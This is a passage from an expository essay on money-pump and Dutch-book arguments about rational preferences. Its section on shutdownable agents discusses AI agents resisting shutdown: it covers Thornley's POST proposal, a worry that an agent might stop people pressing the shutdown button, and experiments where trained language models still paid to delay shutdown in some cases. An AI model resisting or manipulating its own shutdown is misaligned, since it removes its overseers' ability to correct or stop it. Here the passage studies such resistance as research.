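Gustafsson agrees that paying at the first offer is reasonable for an agent with a preference cycle. He blames the cycle because it prevents the agent from relying on itself to keep A. That seems right for an agent that decides piecemeal, but a resolute agent with the same cycle could rely on itself. The loss requires both the cycle and piecemeal choices, which supports Rabinowicz's conditional conclusion. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

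### What each policy asks of a machine

With a $1 fee, the purchasing agent's result depends on how it makes decisions:

| How it decides | What it needs | Simple pump | Persistent trader | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each offer in isolation | A comparison layer | Loses $3 | Loses $3 | Gets C for free |
| Backward induction | A model of the offers and of its own later choices | Gets C for $1 | Loses $3 | Loses $1 |
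| Keeping to a plan | A stored plan that overrides the comparison layer | No loss | No loss | No loss |

Backward induction requires the agent to know which offers will come and how it will respond to each. For a language model whose answers vary between runs, predicting its own responses may be the harder part. But a wrong prediction doesn't always hurt the agent. In the upfront pump, an agent that wrongly expected to refuse C would decline the first two offers and then take C for free.

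*McClennen on Resolute Choice* notes that a resolute agent must be able to evaluate options and remember in order to carry out an earlier plan. A language model that starts each session with no record of the last one can't keep to a plan unless the surrounding software stores the plan and supplies it again. Even then, the model might read the plan, compare A with C and choose C.

The company could enforce the plan outside the model. Ordinary code could reject every offer that conflicts with the plan, without calling the comparison layer, or the company could withdraw the agent's permission to sign contracts once it has settled on A. Gustafsson doubts that people can make themselves unable to deviate just by adopting a plan, but software can remove an agent's ability to deviate. He also points out that binding oneself, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, is an extra option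 that the original pump doesn't include. If setting up the restriction cost $2, paying the trader $1 once would be cheaper, though the restriction might pay for itself if the trader kept coming back.

Binding also makes the agent less flexible. An agent that can't leave contract A will miss a new contract that is better on price, speed and reliability. It could instead follow what Rabinowicz calls a strategy, which assigns a move to every point in the series, including points the agent doesn't expect to reach. Three rounds of accepting or refusing give seven points and twenty rounds give more than a million, so in practice the agent would need general rules for which offers to accept.

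## Options the agent does not rank

An agent with no preference cycle can still violate completeness by leaving some options unranked. Suppose the company replaces the purchasing agent's majority rule with a stricter one, under which the agent prefers one contract to another only if at least one criterion favours the first and none favours the second. Contract A costs $1,000 and is more reliable than B, but B, at $1,050, is faster, so the agent does not rank them.

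It still has to sign one of the two, and a random pick wouldn't show whether it was indifferent or had a preferential gap.

### The sweetening test

A tester can distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking by making one option slightly better. Let A⁺ be contract A at $990. An agent that is indifferent between A and B, and prefers A⁺ to A, should also prefer A⁺ to B. The purchasing agent prefers A⁺ to A but still has no preference between A⁺ and B, because B is faster. It was therefore not indifferent between A and B.

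The tester also has to check that the agent prefers A⁺ to A, because an agent that didn't care about $10 wouldn't prefer A⁺ to B either. A single improvement that the agent prefers to A but not to B is enough to show a gap. If the agent does prefer the improved option to B, it isn't necessarily indifferent between A and B, because a smaller improvement might not have produced that preference. The test also assumes transitivity, so it can't rule out intransitive indifference, like that of the traveller who remains indifferent between Austin and Boston when one trip costs a dollar more.

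In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), a paper on AI agents that don't resist being turned off, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. In his example, someone chooses randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

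This gap is local, because a big enough change would close it. If the shop put raisins in the mint, Thornley would choose pistachio. A gap is global if no improvement or worsening would close it. No change in price would close the purchasing agent's gap between A and B, since A would still be more reliable and B would still be faster, but a faster version of A could close it.

### The souring and sweetening pumps

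Both pumps start with the agent holding A and a free offer to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader makes a second offer:

- In the souring pump, it can swap B for A⁻, which is contract A with a $1 fee.
- In the sweetening pump, it can swap B for A⁺.

The agent does not rank B against any of these versions of A, so its preferences allow it to accept or refuse each offer. If it accepts both offers in the souring pump, it ends with A⁻ when it could have kept A. If it refuses the first offer in the sweetening pump, it keeps A when it could have had A⁺. Here the trader takes nothing from the agent, so this isn't strictly a money pump, but the agent has still followed a dominated strategy.

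The fee in the souring pump can be large. Contract A at $1,500 is still more reliable than B, so an agent that accepts every swap its preferences allow would pay a $500 fee as readily as a $1 fee.

Unlike an agent with a preference cycle, an agent with a gap doesn't strictly prefer any of the swaps that lead to its loss, so the trader can't be sure of a profit. If the agent flips a coin at each offer, it has a one-in-four chance of ending with A⁻ in the souring pump and a one-in-two chance of keeping A in the sweetening pump.

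### Rules for choosing without a ranking

Whether the agent goes wrong depends on the rule it uses when its preferences don't settle the matter:

| Rule | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap its preferences allow | Ends with A⁻ | Ends with A⁺ |
| Swap only for something it prefers | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Never take an option worse than one it turned down | Ends with A or B | Ends with A, B or A⁺ |
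| Never follow a series of choices that leads to a worse result than another available series | Ends with A or B | Ends with B or A⁺ |

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested the second rule in 2019. He pictures an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a trade. The purchasing agent would have one subagent each for price, speed and reliability. The reliability subagent vetoes the swap from A to B, which protects the agent from the souring pump but also stops it from reaching A⁺. Thornley adds that a rule of sticking with the status quo gives no guidance when there is no obvious status quo, such as when the agent is choosing its first contract.

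Thornley proposed the third rule in 2023. Under this rule, an agent in the souring pump that has given up A for B will refuse A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than the A it gave up. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it has no preference between B and A⁻.

The same holds in other series of offers, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose it gives up A for a later choice between B and a fourth contract, D. The rule could force it to act against a preference only if B were worse than A, so that the rule excluded B, and D were worse than B. By transitivity, D would then also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

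This makes the rule easier to defend than resolute choice by an agent with a preference cycle, because that agent may have to refuse a contract it prefers. Gustafsson's objection still applies, because he thinks it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to someone building an agent, who cares whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can.

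But the third rule doesn't help in the sweetening pump, because an agent that refuses the first offer has turned down B, and A isn't worse than B. Thornley later proposed the fourth rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule after a similar one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. An agent following it rejects any series of trades that leads to a worse result than another available series, and chooses freely among the rest. Keeping A is worse than swapping twice to get A⁺, so the agent accepts B and can then keep it or take A⁺.

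Wentworth objected that an agent often doesn't know which trades will come later. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the first swap as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that taking B will lead to an offer of A⁺, and the agent would accept that offer with probability p, then taking B gives it A⁺ with probability p/2 and B otherwise, and it can compare that lottery with A. He argues that if the agent has no idea that A⁺ might be offered, keeping A is no more a mistake than failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

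### What Petersen proved

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned this reply into a set of theorems. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to.

The theorems require that no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons contain a strict preference. This excludes the three-contract cycle, but preferences can still be incomplete or even intransitive.

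Under Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first rules out any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it. It then picks any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than another at an earlier point. At the second offer of the souring pump, the agent can keep B or take A⁻, and neither is worse than the other. But the plan that ends with A⁻ was worse than keeping A at the start, so the agent keeps B.

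The results depend on how the agent looks ahead:

| How it decides | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, without the rule's look back at earlier plans | No chance events | Unexploitable |
| Picks its favourite plan afresh at each step | No chance events, or chance events whose probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | Opportunistic |
| Backward induction | Chance events of any kind | Opportunistic |

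The rule's second step is essential in the last row, since Petersen shows that backward induction with only the first step can still miss sure gains. Resolute agents are opportunistic almost by definition, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another when they made it.

These theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves lead an agent into dominated strategies. They apply to finite series of choices where the agent knows the possible choices in advance, though it needn't know how chance events will turn out.

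Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. For cases where the agent knows the possible choices in advance, he offers a conceptual argument, not a theorem. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one at random and starts walking towards it. We can then predict where the mule will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option.

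He does have theorems for agents that face more choices after the one they thought was last. If the new choices contain no new options, the agent stays free to pick among all the options that were acceptable at the start. If they contain new options, it may lose some of that freedom. For example, an agent that gave up A for B and then gets an unexpected offer of A⁻ has to keep B, although it ranks neither B nor A⁻ above the other.

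Petersen proves a limit on this loss of freedom when there are no chance events. He sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can always choose freely from a set that includes at least one option from each class.

Sorting options this way requires comparability to be transitive, a strong condition that the purchasing agent doesn't meet. The agent can rank C at $1,100 against C at $999, and it prefers C at $999 to A at $1,000 because C is then better on all three criteria, but it can't rank C at $1,100 against A. The limit therefore doesn't cover this agent, or any agent with a local gap. It is better suited to global gaps, such as those in Thornley's shutdown proposal.

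### Whether the gaps would last

Some critics reply that an agent that uses its memory this way looks as though it has complete preferences. It gave up A for B and then refused A⁻, just as an agent that ranks B above A⁻ would. But a single series of choices isn't enough to show that its preferences are complete. Petersen points out that the agent, offered A, A⁺ and B together, might take B today and A⁺ tomorrow. An observer who inferred from the first choice that it preferred B would then predict the second wrongly.

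The critics' point is stronger over the long run. Each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices, so an agent that never forgets could eventually have no freedom left. Thornley accepts that this could happen once the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

Wentworth and David Lorell made a more serious argument in 2023. They claim that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to complete them, because its subagents can all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

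For example, suppose a coin flip each morning decides which trade the purchasing agent faces. On heads, it holds A and can swap it for B. On tails, it holds B and can swap it for A⁺. It has four possible policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ranking that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A | B | None |
| Accept both swaps | B | A⁺ | A⁺ ≻ B ≻ A |
| Accept only on heads | B | B | B ≻ A⁺ ≻ A |
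| Accept only on tails | A | A⁺ | A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B |

Accepting both swaps gives the agent the same 50% chance of B as refusing both, but replaces its chance of A with an equal chance of A⁺. If its preferences satisfy independence, it should prefer to accept both. Choosing at random each morning is also worse than accepting both, since it gives the agent a 25% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and only a 25% chance of A⁺. An agent with complete preferences could follow any of the three remaining policies.

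Thornley answers that Wentworth and Lorell considered only agents that refuse any swap a subagent opposes. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule already accepts B in the sweetening pump, so it doesn't need an agreement among its subagents to reach A⁺. In the coin-flip example, the rule forbids refusing both swaps, provided the agent compares whole policies before the flip. It doesn't determine which of the other three policies the agent picks. But an agent that picks one and keeps to it acts exactly as if it had a complete ranking of these options, which is a large part of what Wentworth and Lorell predicted.

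His second answer is that the agent would have no reason to complete its own preferences. An agent that can foresee the trades can avoid dominated strategies by planning, and one that can't foresee them doesn't know what it is missing. The remaining possibility is that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, completes the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, choosing B over A would lead to an offer of A⁺. In the second, choosing A over B would lead to an offer of B⁺, a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is. If the first situation has a 60% probability, a designer can reduce the chance to 40% by making the agent always choose B. The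 chance can be reduced to zero only if the agent looks ahead.

Whether it helps an agent to rank all its options depends on which trades it is likely to face. Thornley concedes that a designer might complete an agent's preferences, and that ordinary training might make this hard to avoid. He also concedes that an agent may have no reason to protect its gaps, the pairs of options it does not rank. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would make it choose Y. But if it has a gap between them, a new preference for X would only make it choose something it was already willing to choose. He argues in his 2025 paper that money pumps give an agent that can keep to a plan no reason to complete its preferences, but an agent could still lose its gaps for another reason or for no reason.

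### An agent with no preference about when it shuts down

Thornley wants agents to have gaps in their preferences because of the shutdown problem, the problem of building capable agents that let people turn them off. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015 and by Thornley in 2024 both assume complete preferences. They suggest that an agent with such preferences that also meets some other plausible conditions will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down.

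The reason is the same as in the sweetening test. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, slightly improving the long run will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. Slightly improving the short run instead will make the agent seek shutdown. With a global gap, neither change would create a preference.

Thornley presented an earlier version of his proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), where he looked for preferences that would keep an agent both useful and willing to shut down. The 2025 paper calls its condition on the agent's preferences Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Part of the appeal is that developers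 wouldn't have to give the agent the right goals first, since even an agent that wanted only to make paperclips could satisfy POST.

POST covers certain outcomes, while an agent in the real world faces risks. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property that he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. In this example, an agent can spend 2 points to make an early shutdown less likely:

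| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% chance, score 10 | 50% chance, score 30 | 20 |
| Pay to delay | 10% chance, score 8 | 90% chance, score 28 | 26 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would pay. A neutral agent compares 10 with 8 and 30 with 28, finds that paying makes it worse off at each length, and doesn't pay. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

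Thornley says that these agents' preferences are incomplete over trajectories but complete in deployment, which complicates the debate about completeness. An agent in the real world can seldom rule out shutdown at any particular time, so each of its options usually has some chance of every trajectory length, and the agent can rank them using Neutrality+.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent that chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it might choose one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it, even though it had no preference about the button beforehand. He thinks this lack of preference has to show in the agent's behaviour, so that it never spends resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough for safe shutdown, which also requires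 Thornley's further conditions. Petersen's theorems establish only that the agent avoids dominated strategies, which is a separate property from allowing shutdown.

### Tests of the shutdown proposal

The usual training methods tend to produce agents that always choose the same option in the same situation. Under Thornley's definition of preference, such agents have complete preferences. To create a gap in those preferences, developers have to train the agent to choose randomly between trajectories of different lengths.

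In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a trajectory length. The agent goes through the same situation 32 times. It can't tell which lengths it chose before, so it can't deliberately alternate between them. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

The researchers first trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality by how randomly the agent chose between an earlier and a later shutdown, with 1 meaning an even split, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected before the shutdown time it had chosen. In new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 on each measure. They were also 11% to 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, which surprised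 the researchers.

The team then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. Before training, Qwen chose a long trajectory with 99.5% probability and Llama with 78.9%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50% on new tasks, and the models almost never chose a bad option. POST requires this pattern, but the experiment isn't a full sweetening test because every prompt included the good option of each length. The results therefore don't show whether the models would still split evenly between a good short trajectory and a bad long one.

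A harder test used choices like the one in the table above, where paying to delay shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. This training had included no choices with chance outcomes.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

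A fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to delay shutdown. Training moved both models closer to this, but each would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Control prompts suggested that Qwen had learned roughly the intended rule, since it favoured delaying shutdown when this improved the score at each length. Llama had become reluctant to delay shutdown even then, so it may have learned to avoid the option instead of weighing its effect on the score. Neither model carried out a real task or had any real means of resisting shutdown.

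Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes an agent give up too much usefulness. In one of his grid worlds, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thorstad likens the agent to a person who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

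The comparison describes neutral agents accurately, but developers who adopt the proposal want the agent to ignore how its actions affect when it shuts down. Thorstad's objection is strongest for tasks that an agent can do well only by keeping itself running. He thinks that whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how much capable agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and that theorems and experiments don't yet show that they would resist when the result would be catastrophic.

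## Inconsistent choices between gambles

An agent can rank every pair of options without a cycle and still choose inconsistently when chance is involved. Suppose an agent compares two options:

- X is $1 million for certain.
- Y is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

The agent prefers X. But given a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, it chooses the chance of $5 million, because it will probably get nothing either way and the bigger prize is almost as likely.

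These preferences violate independence. An 11% chance of X is an 11% chance of $1 million, and an 11% chance of Y is a 10% chance of $5 million, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. Both gambles otherwise pay nothing, so under independence an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer an 11% chance of X to an 11% chance of Y.

### Paying to swap there and back

A trader is about to draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The agent starts with a promise of X if the number is 11 or lower. The trader sells two swaps for $1 each:

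1. Before the draw, the agent can swap its 11% chance of X for an 11% chance of Y. It prefers the chance of Y, so it pays.
2. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent now holds Y and can swap it for X. It prefers X, so it pays again.

| Number drawn | Without trading | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | $1 million | $1 million, less $2 |
| 12–100 | Nothing | Nothing, less $1 |

The draw determines only whether the agent loses one fee or two.

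An agent that looks ahead would foresee swapping back and refuse the first offer. Gustafsson avoids this problem by having the trader charge at the start, as in the upfront pump for cycles. The agent now begins with the 11% chance of Y, and the trader asks for $1 to go away. If the agent doesn't pay, the trader will wait for the draw and, if the number is 11 or lower, offer X in exchange for Y at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, so not paying leaves it with an 11% chance of X. It would rather keep the chance of Y and lose $1, so it pays. It could have kept the chance of Y for free by declining both offers.

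This pump works only if the agent's preference reverses outright. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also has to exclude an agent that prefers X to Y but is indifferent between an 11% chance of each. Gustafsson derives a reversal from these preferences:

1. Because X ≻ Y, there is a slightly worse version of X, X⁻, such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.
2. An 11% chance of X⁻ is worse than an 11% chance of X.
3. The agent is indifferent between an 11% chance of X and an 11% chance of Y, so by transitivity it prefers the chance of Y to the chance of X⁻.
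4. But it prefers X⁻ to Y, so its preference reverses.

An agent that ignores very small probabilities could reject the second step. If it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize as worthless, it is indifferent between that chance of X and the same chance of X⁻. Gustafsson thinks even a cautious agent should prefer the better prize at the same odds. His argument for this stronger version of independence also assumes completeness, so it doesn't cover agents with preferential gaps.

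### The Allais choices

The example comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. With numbered tickets, his four lotteries are:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| L4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

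Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No utility function produces both preferences, because preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.11·u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.01·u($0), and preferring L4 to L3 requires it to be smaller. The preferences therefore can't be explained by saying that a fifth million is worth less to someone than the first.

Economists often treat the Allais pattern as a fact about how people actually choose. Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2019) stresses that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person may choose. If Allais was right, the choices are evidence against the independence axiom.

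Allais didn't ask people to compare X and Y on their own. On tickets 1 to 11, L1 and L3 give X, while L2 and L4 give Y. Whichever of X and Y the agent prefers, one of its two Allais choices reverses that preference, and the trader can use that choice:

| Preferred on its own | Agent starts with | Pays $1 before the draw for | Pays $1 if the number is 1–11 to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | L3 | L4 | Y for X |
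| Y | L2 | L1 | X for Y |

In both cases, the agent ends with what its original lottery would have paid, less $1 or $2.

An agent might also be indifferent between X and Y or not rank them. For this case, Gustafsson has a pump that uses only the two Allais preferences. The trader flips a coin before the draw:

| Coin | Agent gets | Trader then offers, for $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | L3 | L4 |
| Tails | L2 | L1 |

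The agent would accept either offer. But before the flip, its overall chances are the same whether it plans to accept or refuse: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. If it accepts, it pays $2 without improving those chances. When the trader offers to skip the later swaps for $1, an agent that looks ahead pays. Whatever the results of the coin flip and the draw, it ends up with $1 less than if it had refused every offer.

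The same pump works on a pattern of choices named after Daniel Ellsberg, in which people avoid unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. The trader starts the agent with a bet on red or yellow if the coin lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. After the flip, he charges the agent to swap to the bet it prefers: black or yellow after heads, red after tails. The agent's overall chance of winning is 50% with or without the swaps, however many balls are black.

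### Valuing a gamble as a whole

The simple pump assumes that an agent that prefers X to Y in a separate choice will still prefer X after the draw. Machina (1989) rejects this assumption in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In his view, a risk the agent has run still counts in its later choices. An agent that bought L4 ran an 89% risk of drawing a ticket above 11 and getting nothing. If it draws 11 or lower, it may still want Y, as it planned, even though it would choose X without that history. In that case, it refuses the second swap and keeps the lottery it paid for.

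In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers flipping a coin to simply choosing one. If her preferences satisfied independence, she would consider the flip no better than choosing. Once the coin has landed on heads, she wants Abigail to have the treat, so Benjamin's earlier chance of getting it still matters to her.

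Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that "Abigail gets the treat fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat unfairly". With the outcomes described this way, she doesn't need to care about the branch that didn't happen. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that the usual worries about inconsistency over time apply to preferences for fairness as well as to attitudes to risk.

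Someone could similarly defend the Allais choices without rejecting the independence axiom, by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing in L4. If it is reasonable to care about that difference, ticket 1 gives different outcomes in L2 and L4, so the choices don't violate independence.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends agents that really do violate the axiom. Her theory, set out in a 2013 book, adds an attitude to risk to the usual utilities and probabilities. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome, plus each possible step up in utility multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, uses r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight.

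Suppose Rhoda's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. L2 is then worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 to her. The other values are:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Rhoda's value | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0121 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.65 |

Rhoda makes both Allais choices but prefers Y to X on its own. L1 guarantees her a million dollars. A trader can threaten to offer her Y in place of the million if the number is 11 or lower. She knows she would accept, which would turn L1 into L2. Because she prefers L1 to L2, she pays him not to make the offer. If her utility rises evenly between nothing and $1 million, she would pay almost $9,900.

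Buchak claims that Rhoda is rational over time whether she keeps to a plan or looks ahead. If she keeps to a plan, she declines Y and gets the full million. If she looks ahead and can't rely on herself to decline Y, the defence is that she never really had the option of keeping L1 for free, so paying was her best choice. The philosopher Rachael Briggs disputes this defence.

Gustafsson gives the same answer as he does for preference cycles, that paying may be Rhoda's best choice but her preferences are to blame for it. He also counts the lost branch as a sunk cost. After a low number comes up, nothing she does can bring back tickets 12 to 100, so he sees no reason for her to treat X and Y differently from someone offered them for the first time.

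The dispute is about whether an agent should take into account branches that can no longer happen, and the money pump argument assumes that it shouldn't. The economist Peter Hammond observed that an agent must maximise expected utility if it ignores these branches and always wants to carry out its earlier plans. An agent that violates independence therefore has to give up one of these habits. If it ignores the branches, it will sometimes want to abandon its plan, and a trader can charge it for doing so. If it takes them into account, it can avoid the loss, but it has to justify choosing differently between the same two options because of something that didn't happen.

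A comparison layer that receives only X and Y after the draw can't follow Machina's approach, because it has no record of the lottery they came from.

### Absolute priorities

Some agents satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent that avoiding a data breach comes before any saving. The agent always picks the contract with the lower chance of a breach, and considers average cost only when the chances are equal. It prefers saving $100 to saving nothing, but it won't accept even a tiny increase in the chance of a breach to do so.

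A trader can't force this agent into a sure loss. Its preferences contain no cycle, and because they satisfy independence, a chance event doesn't reverse them. Gustafsson concedes this for a similar rule, which compares the chances of the worst outcome first, then the next worst, and so on.

He offers two arguments that come close to a money pump. In one, the agent holds a contract that saves $100 but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach, and the trader offers to remove that chance for $99. The agent accepts, and would pay the same if the chance were one in a trillion. The trader gets $99 and almost certainly has to do nothing, because a breach was so unlikely.

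The other argument concerns an agent that values winning some prize above everything else. It will pay a fixed fee for any chance of the prize, however small, so the trader can sell it a tiny chance and almost certainly keep both the fee and the prize.

For these arguments, Gustafsson needs a new principle that a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed amount for a change that is almost certain to make no difference. He admits that this may be less plausible than the rule against sure losses. If a breach is infinitely worse than any expense, paying $99 to remove a tiny chance of one isn't clearly a mistake. Gustafsson answers that the agent would then pay any finite sum for the tiniest reduction in risk, which seems fanatical. But he grants that an infinite difference in value might justify this.

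This is a large concession, because an agent with an absolute priority treats the difference as infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value, along with risk aversion, among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

The company can still decide that the rule is too expensive, because a trader who found a new one-in-a-billion risk every day could keep charging the agent until its budget ran out. If the company instead told the agent to treat a breach as a loss of $1 billion, removing each of those risks would be worth $1, and the agent would refuse to pay $99.

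## Betting against an agent's stated probabilities

Most of the gambles so far, such as those with numbered tickets, had known odds. A working agent usually has to estimate the odds itself, for example the chance of a data breach under each contract, and its estimates can contradict one another even if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The agent that put a 60% chance on a server outage and a 60% chance on no outage had contradictory estimates, and it lost 20 cents on two tickets. De Finetti's theorem extends the example to any finite set of events.

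### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose an agent states a probability for each of several events, and a trader can buy or sell $1 tickets on them at those prices, as in the outage example. The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using results of this kind to test AI systems. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem as an equivalence between two conditions:

1. No set of bets at the agent's prices loses it money in every possible case.
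2. The stated probabilities extend to a probability measure covering every event that can be built from the original ones with "and", "or" and "not".

The second condition implies the first because, if the stated probabilities all come from one measure, every ticket has an expected profit of zero under that measure, and so does any set of tickets. Bets with an expected profit of zero can't win in every case. The converse is more informative, because it means that a trader can find a Dutch book against any contradiction among the probabilities, however indirect.

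The theorem doesn't by itself show that incoherent probabilities are irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the threat of a book only in passing, which led to considerable debate about what he meant to show and whether the argument can be made cogent. An agent that states a probability of 60% hasn't promised to buy every ticket offered at 60 cents, and a forecaster that never bets can't lose money to a trader. The amount it could lose if it did bet is still a useful measure of how far its probabilities contradict one another. A tester can calculate this amount from the forecasts and the logical relations between the events, without waiting for the outcomes.

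### The largest sure profit

To calculate the loss, the tester lists the most specific outcomes the events can distinguish, ω₁ to ωₘ. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for event Eᵢ, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if Eᵢ happens in outcome ωⱼ and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses how many $1 tickets to hold on each event, bᵢ, with negative numbers for tickets it sells. Its largest guaranteed profit is:

L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

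The inner part is the trader's profit in its worst outcome, which the trader tries to maximize. Without the limit on total stakes, the trader could double any sure profit by doubling every bet. The stake here is the amount a ticket can pay out, not its price. This maximization problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when the list of outcomes is short.

In the outage example, the trader sells half a ticket on an outage and half a ticket on no outage. It collects 60 cents and pays out 50, for a sure profit of 10 cents per dollar staked.

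That number is also the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, if we measure distance by the largest change to any single probability. The nearest coherent probabilities are 50% for each event, and each differs from the agent's by 10 percentage points.

The guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance. Suppose a coherent forecast q differs from the agent's by at most d on every event. If the tickets were priced according to q, the trader's expected profit under q would be zero. The agent's prices can raise that by at most d per dollar staked, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one.

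A game between the trader and an opponent shows that the trader can always earn the full distance. The trader chooses the bets, and the opponent chooses a probability for each outcome to keep the trader's expected profit low. By the minimax theorem, the trader earns the same amount whoever moves first. If the trader moves first, the opponent does best by picking the outcome that is worst for the trader, so the trader earns L(p). If the opponent moves first, its probabilities determine a coherent forecast q, and the trader does best by staking the whole dollar on the event where q and the agent's forecast differ most. The opponent therefore chooses the q nearest to the agent's forecast, and the trader earns the distance between them.

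### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran this calculation on forecasts of stock returns. They drew 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. In the basic version, they gave a model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without the company's name. They sorted the next day's return into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about all 14 events that combine one, two or three bins. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

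In one particularly incoherent set of forecasts, three answers gave the trader its profit:

| Next day's return | Stated probability | Trader's bet | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
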